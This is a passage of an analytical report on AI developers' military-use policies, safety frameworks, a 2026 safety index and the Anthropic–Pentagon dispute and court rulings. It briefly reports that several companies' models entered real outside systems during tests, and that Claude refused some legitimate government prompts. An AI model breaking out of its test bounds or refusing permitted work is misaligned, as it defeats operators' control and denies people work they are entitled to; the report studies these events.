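Four developers relaxed their rules between January 2024 and February 2025. A race to the bottom could explain this, but so could a change in what the US government wanted or the growing usefulness of models to armed forces. On 24 October 2024, the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, and OpenAI published its own statement on national security work the same day. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, and none of the companies has publicly given a competitor's military sales as its reason.

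### Where the companies do cite their rivals

Developers have been more open about competition in their safety frameworks, which are published plans for handling catastrophic risks. The frameworks don't govern ordinary military sales, but in them companies have said what they will do if a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must meet three conditions:

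- OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". By severe harm it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements," and set out the conditions for doing so in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the first sentence, but the conditions allow less than that sentence alone suggests. Still, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Its chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and he can act without waiting for the company's safety advisory group, though the board may reverse his decision.

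The clause rests on what OpenAI calls marginal risk. If attackers can already use a rival's unguarded model, a weaker filter on OpenAI's model may give them little extra help. A military supplier can likewise argue that refusing a sale achieves nothing if another company will make it. The argument is sometimes correct, but it ties a company's minimum standard to the conduct of the least careful developer. Even with the requirement to stay "more protective", OpenAI can weaken its safeguards as long as the rival's are weaker still.

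The clause appears to still be in force. The index listed the April 2025 version as current in June 2026. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Since OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause.

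### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause training dates from its 2023 policy. As quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of tiered safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The 2023 policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an emergency caused by a reckless actor, and in 2024 the company added that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

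Anthropic loosened some details of its safety policy before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. Two months later it decided that its security standard for dangerous models no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes. For instance, it found that testing every three months took up time staff could have used to improve the tests. That explanation is plausible, but a company short of time would also want fewer deadlines.

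The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further by dropping the general promise to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the new approach as a response to a collective action problem. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

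This is the clearest evidence in the record that competition weakened a promise, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. That explanation is also flattering, since it puts part of the blame on other people. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports a different explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change. He thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments, and he was not at Anthropic when it made them. If he is right, Anthropic should have revised the policy even without a race. The company would then be less cynical, but it would also have made a public promise without thinking it through.

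Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". This means it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause, so nobody can know whether it would have stopped training.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits Anthropic to delaying in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument too, in which case Anthropic must at least match them. If several companies are close together and one of them is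 careless, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to wait. Pausing would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is probably also when the public would most want it to pause.

Later revisions have tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, but did not commit to doing so. In July it required itself to disclose when it had removed material from public risk reports, but narrowed guaranteed access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

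Anthropic also rewrote the definition of "highly capable". In February a model qualified if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Since July a model has qualified if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the overall pace of progress and a further acceleration seems likely. Even a dramatic speedup from AI tools would not meet the second condition if other factors slowed research by as much. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The new definition is more precise but may be harder to meet, and Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay don't apply until a model meets it.

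Anthropic's policy mostly doesn't cover military work. The company lists weapons development as a field where automated research could threaten international security, but for now it tests only for automated AI research. The officer in charge of the policy reviews major contracts for consistency with it. But that review concerns catastrophes on the scale of threats to human survival, so a contract to use AI for choosing military targets could pass without difficulty.

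Other developers have moved the same way. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its own. xAI has thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure linking them to release decisions. A reviewer complained that in all the developers' frameworks "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The race models in the previous section suggest that conditional restraint can work well if each company can see what the others are doing. The companies have written such conditions but have not agreed on how to verify whether they are met.

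### What the safety ratings measure

For the July 2026 index, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas. The table gives the results for the developers discussed here, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

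| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but C+ in its text. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, about one step on the letter scale. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on that gap or whether one or two of them produced it. Anthropic leads xAI by two full grades, which is much harder to explain by disagreement among reviewers. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios' report on the index, stressed that voluntary commitments were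 eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

The scores are a very poor measure of military conduct. The institute added "Military Use of AI" to the index this year as one of nine indicators under current harms, alongside others such as benchmark results, watermarking and user privacy, but it isn't scored separately. The grading scale for current harms refers to safety failures and resistance to attack, and has no guidance on how to mark a company that sells to an army. Grok's production of sexualised images, including images of minors, contributed heavily to xAI's F.

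The experts explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They credited its red line on domestic surveillance and criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported connection to a deadly strike in Iran. Anthropic was also the only company the index advised to establish stronger safeguards for military use. It may have received this attention because its dispute with the Pentagon had made its military work unusually visible to the experts. The assessment therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's military conduct was the worst, or that its B− was a reward for military restraint.

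The index has other weaknesses. The institute relies mostly on public information and has to assume that official company reports are true. A company that publishes more gives the reviewers more to reward. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but a developer could reject that call and still be a careful military supplier.

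SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the index's section on safety frameworks, so agreement between the two ratings would not be independent confirmation. Neither ranks military suppliers.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

The index also came too early to cover incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while technology firms pitched ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

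These incidents weaken the companies' claims to differ from one another. Usage policies and red lines govern what a customer may do, but the tests raised the question of whether a developer can keep its own model within bounds. The company with the best safety grade failed in the same general way as its rivals. A military buyer who chose Anthropic for its principles would still have needed separate evidence that its models stay where operators put them. Companies can also observe a test much more closely than a classified deployment, so they should be cautious about promising what a model will never do on a network they can't see.

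Counting incidents would not produce a fair ranking, though. A company that tests more aggressively and searches its records more carefully will find more incidents, and one that discloses nothing will look safest. It would be more useful to compare companies that ran similar tests under similar conditions and let the same outsiders examine the results.

### Which promises lasted

Every developer in the record that had a general ban on military use has removed it or made exceptions to it, and none has restored its ban. In smaller moves toward restriction, OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance to its 2026 agreement after public criticism, and Anthropic wrote its two red lines into its policy exceptions. Both changes came when the public was paying close attention, which suggests public pressure can work against commercial pressure, at least for a while.

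The evidence that competition caused the retreat is stronger for safety frameworks than for military policies. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows weaker safeguards in response to a rival, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. The military policy changes came close together and involved a customer with a great deal of money and influence, but there is no comparable admission that competition caused them. People who believe that competition leaves no developer trustworthy can fairly cite the frameworks, but they need more evidence to extend that claim to military sales.

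The companies still differ in how they limit military use. Anthropic has refused two specific uses, OpenAI has published red lines but relies more on technical controls, Google has endorsed a consensus that contains a flexible word, and xAI has put little emphasis on limits. Anthropic and xAI are far apart. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closer to one another, and all three now do work that their earlier policies would have ruled out or made difficult.

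Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years, but for most of that time the company could sell the Pentagon what it wanted to sell without breaking the pledge. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years and was never tested. The only clear case of a developer keeping a military limit despite known and serious consequences is Anthropic's refusal in February 2026. That single case concerned two narrow uses, but it supports giving more weight to a specific promise that a company has already kept despite such consequences than to a broad statement of principle, which companies in this record have usually dropped once it would have prevented a sale.

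## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

The two limits that Anthropic defended in February 2026 had always been part of its policy on military use of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

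For two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon gave the company its July 2025 award. Lin found no document from before March 2026 in which the Pentagon identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in a memorandum, which used the phrase "any lawful use".

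Between December and early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet run them reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could meet his objection to autonomous weapons, but his objection to surveillance would mostly remain until Congress changed the law.

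The emails were courteous, but both sides also stated their positions in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

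Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat. The contradiction is only partial, since a customer can depend on a product and still distrust its maker, but it suggests that Hegseth was looking for leverage more than responding to a danger he had already found.

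Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### From a social media post to a designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it heavily, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. Trump called Anthropic "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it was trying to dictate how the military fights.

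A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have harmed Anthropic much more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Amazon, for example, is a military contractor that also hosts Claude on its cloud. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made Amazon choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for this part of the order, though he never withdrew it.

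Michael completed the formal justification, a four-page risk memorandum, on Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. Lin dates that order to 5 March, and the appeals court dates it to 6 March.

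Anthropic kept looking for language the Pentagon would accept after refusing its terms, and even after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin's order does not describe the wording under discussion, so outsiders can't tell which side had moved or how much of Anthropic's two limits the wording would have preserved.

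### The Pentagon's reasons

In his memorandum, Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that this risk had grown as the talks went on. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the talks for its own publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". According to Michael, one of Anthropic's leaders then questioned, during active military operations, a use of Claude that the existing contract allowed.

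Michael claims that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic told the department to call whenever it needed an exception. The complaint that Anthropic wanted an approval role is based on this claim. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations.

The operation was the raid that captured Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, reports that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. But press reports that Anthropic had submitted to the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop its technology from being used in the raid, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The record before Lin did not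 settle whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the raid or its morality. A commander could reasonably find such a question unwelcome, but it is weak evidence that the company would sabotage an operation.

The Pentagon had better evidence that Claude sometimes refuses tasks. The appeals court observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. The case supports the Pentagon's worry about unexpected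 refusals, which could be much more serious in a war than in a health agency. It does not support the Pentagon's warning that Anthropic might deliberately disable the model.

Supporters of the Pentagon think courts should give that operational uncertainty more weight. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection is a reason to change suppliers, but not to designate one a supply chain risk.

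### Why two courts reached different results

The department had acted under two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress enacted in 2010 to address concerns about attacks on military systems through their suppliers. The statute applies when "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin also reviewed the posts by Trump and Hegseth.

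The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to hear challenges to such exclusions.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted that no such measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's rules also require a risk assessment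 from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

The government's account of the danger had also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. His declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed the risk from updates instead. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the remaining reason for singling out the company was distrust of it.

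Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. Her best evidence was the government's own memorandum, in which Michael listed hostile press statements among the reasons the risk had grown. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

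The D.C. Circuit looked less favourable to Anthropic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch. Katsas replied that the company influences what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

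The table compares the rulings on the points that decided them.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is hostile intent needed? | The risk must be one of sabotage or similar subversion | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
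| Notice | Required beforehand, because nobody had shown any urgency | Could come afterwards, because of the need to move quickly |
| Less intrusive measures | No evidence that officials considered them | The secretary could choose "a clean break" |

The different statutes explain only part of this. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the 2010 law. But the courts also disagreed about speech and fair procedure, even though the same Constitution applied in both. Lin treated Anthropic's private and public statements about its red lines as protected speech. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the refusal as a business position, and asked mainly whether the Pentagon had punished the company for supporting AI regulation. The two courts were also judging different acts. Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the most openly punitive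 language, were directly at issue only in California.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage", and argued that it should also be read to involve deception. On her reading, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

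The majority's reading fits the phrase "any person", but it covers many suppliers. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and regularly replaces them with new versions. OpenAI, which controls its own safety stack, seems to meet the same definition. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of greater uncertainty for contractors. If the definition covers nearly every supplier, the secretary has discretion over which ones to exclude.

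### What remains in force

The exclusion under the 2018 law stands, so neither the Pentagon nor its contractors can install Claude in the department's information systems. Lin's ruling struck down the designation under the 2010 law and Hegseth's ban on other commercial dealings, and it stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order. A defence contractor should therefore be able to use Claude for work unrelated to the military, and a civilian agency can buy it. Neither court required the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department has since said that it stopped using it.

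On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

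In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation political theatre on 2 March and predicted that it would not last. Lin agreed about the 2010 law, but the Pentagon has so far still been able to exclude the company under the 2018 law.

### Did politics cause the break?

The administration may already have disliked Anthropic, with the contract dispute giving it an opportunity to act. Amodei said something similar in an internal memo of 27 February, which later leaked. He told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for backing AI regulation, as well as for holding to its red lines. He was an angry participant writing hours after the break, so his view is not independent evidence.

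Hostility between the Trump administration and Anthropic predated the dispute. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, and Anthropic had hired several officials from the Biden administration. It had also lobbied against a bill to stop states from regulating AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of a regulatory strategy "based on fear-mongering". The hostility continued in the posts of 27 February, in which Trump attacked "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth attacked "effective altruism", a movement with ties to many people in AI safety.

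However, the same administration gave Anthropic a Pentagon award in July 2025 and agreed that August to make Claude available to all three branches of government. Officials knew the company's politics by then, so dislike alone can't explain why the break came in February 2026, just after Anthropic refused a term that the department wanted from every supplier. In the April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), all three appeal judges, including Henderson, described the refusal as the impetus for the designation.

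Officials were also soon willing to work with the company again. In April, Amodei and senior White House staff discussed cooperation on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. Lin took this as evidence that nobody seriously believed Anthropic was a saboteur. This also weakens the argument that the administration was determined to be rid of Anthropic whatever the company did.

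The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, and the hostility explains more of why it went so much further. Most of Lin's evidence concerns the punishment, but she also inferred from the government's filings that Anthropic could not have avoided it by accepting the terms. This inference seems weak, because Hegseth's ultimatum three days earlier had offered exactly that.

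No company on good terms with the administration is known to have refused the same clause, which makes the two causes much harder to separate. Anthropic may therefore have suffered worse consequences than a politically friendlier supplier would for insisting on the same limit.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was the smallest of Anthropic's losses, and it is unclear when the company lost it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the March notice, but the government argued to Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

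The effect on other customers was more worrying. Over a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Investors also asked questions, and 1789 Capital, a venture firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

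Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because it was trying to persuade a judge that it needed protection, but the government offered no estimate of its own.

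The gains are harder to measure. No reliable figure exists for how much the people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude spent. Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose strongly after the refusal, but businesses were buying Claude mainly to do work for them, so most of that growth would probably have happened anyway. Still, Anthropic lost too few customers and investors, if any, to stop it growing.

The government made a similar argument in court, citing reports of Anthropic's growth from April and June. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had already blocked the broadest measures, which were in effect for only about five weeks, including the week she allowed for an appeal. The exclusion under the 2018 law has applied since March. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence that it could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but they are very little evidence of whether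 it could have survived a ban on dealing with every military contractor, which might have included the companies that supply its computing power.

### Who could afford to refuse next time

Suppose a smaller developer has annual revenue of $500 million and gets 60% of it from defence contractors and related clients. If it lost the same share of that business as Anthropic feared losing, it would lose $150 million to $300 million, or 30% to 60% of its revenue. For Anthropic, even a loss of $5 billion would have been less than a third of its revenue in the third quarter alone. Anthropic could also pay lawyers to fight in two courts, and it waited more than five months for a final ruling in the case it won.

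A company's ability to refuse the Pentagon depends on its reliance on the government as well as its wealth. A small developer with no military customers would lose little by refusing. SpaceX, xAI's parent, is large and well funded, but it sells rocket launches to the government, so officials could retaliate against a business unrelated to Grok. Anthropic was unusually well placed to refuse because it had a fast-growing civilian business and comparatively little military revenue.

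The dispute also gave other suppliers a reason to be cautious. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

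That warning is self-interested, but it describes current law fairly well. The next supplier to refuse should be safe from a ban on all its dealings with military contractors, because the government has conceded that no statute allows one. It could still lose access to the Pentagon's systems, including through its partners, without a finding of bad intent or a prior hearing. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would need evidence of deception to call an openly stated limit a supply chain risk, though it could still end the contract and buy elsewhere.

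## What the contracts allow, and who could detect a breach

OpenAI reached its classified agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It is the only supplier known to have published any of its terms, and it chose which parts to publish. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. Public information about the other suppliers consists almost entirely of court evidence about what Anthropic wanted and a press account of Google's contract.

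Some of this secrecy comes from the type of contract. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules. Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, points out that these agreements don't have to appear on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database.

### OpenAI's clauses, one at a time

The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Its exceptions are narrower than the red lines OpenAI announced alongside them.

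OpenAI's red line on weapons is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract prohibits the models only from "independently" directing such weapons, and only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line on high-stakes automated decisions is also narrower in the contract, which covers only decisions that already need a person's approval under those rules. If no rule requires a person to approve a decision, the published text doesn't stop the department from leaving it to the model.

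Another sentence cites Directive 3000.09 and requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This suggests that the contract does not rule out autonomous weapons, since a ban would leave little need for a testing rule.

OpenAI also claims that the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the department could not gain new permissions by loosening its own policy. This would be valuable, but it is hard to find in the published text. The directive is the only rule cited with a date, and that citation concerns testing. The human-control clause refers to "Department policy" with no date. The surveillance laws have years in their names, but those are the years Congress passed them and don't by themselves exclude later amendments. An unpublished clause may fix the rules in place, but the current directive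 already permits autonomous weapons after senior review.

OpenAI relies more on its cloud-only delivery and its safety stack, over which it has "full discretion". The stack includes classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI doesn't explain what that phrase means, so the researchers might review individual requests or only advise on improving the system.

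The surveillance terms changed within days. The original text required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stronger language, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had not yet signed it.

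Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to surveil Americans at home. A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, which Altman called "a follow-on modification" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Neither published sentence mentions those agencies. The armed services and regional commands have their own intelligence staff, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the promise covers them.

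### What is known of the other suppliers' terms

Anthropic's two red lines prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, regardless of what the law or the department's policy required. Most of the parties' draft wording is secret, so outsiders cannot check how Anthropic would have defined "mass" or "autonomous".

Google extended its existing contract to classified networks in late April 2026. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the key clause from a report in The Information. The parties agree that the department "should not" use the system to monitor Americans en masse, or to choose targets for autonomous weapons or otherwise run them, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government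 asks.

The "should not" in Google's reported clause is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. The clause is also ambiguous, because its words about human oversight may apply to both uses. If they do, it would allow mass surveillance of Americans under appropriate human supervision. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the language "aspirational", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google has not confirmed the terms, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traced the lawful-purpose wording to a single anonymous source.

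In February, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. This limit is more reliable than a contract restriction because Google doesn't have to monitor how the Pentagon uses a product that Google didn't build.

Much less is known about xAI, which agreed in February to put Grok on classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose". The Department of War announced its May agreements with eight companies without releasing the contract text. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress nothing about the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard, and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms.

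| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of safety settings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May not direct them independently where existing rules require human control | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI | Excerpts the company published |
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Set in training; Anthropic can't change a deployed model | Court record |
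| Google | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Press reports, unconfirmed |
| xAI | No limit known | No limit known | Unknown | Press reports of a lawful-use term |

### First example: location data bought from a broker

Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The court didn't rule on buying similar records from a broker, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy them. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

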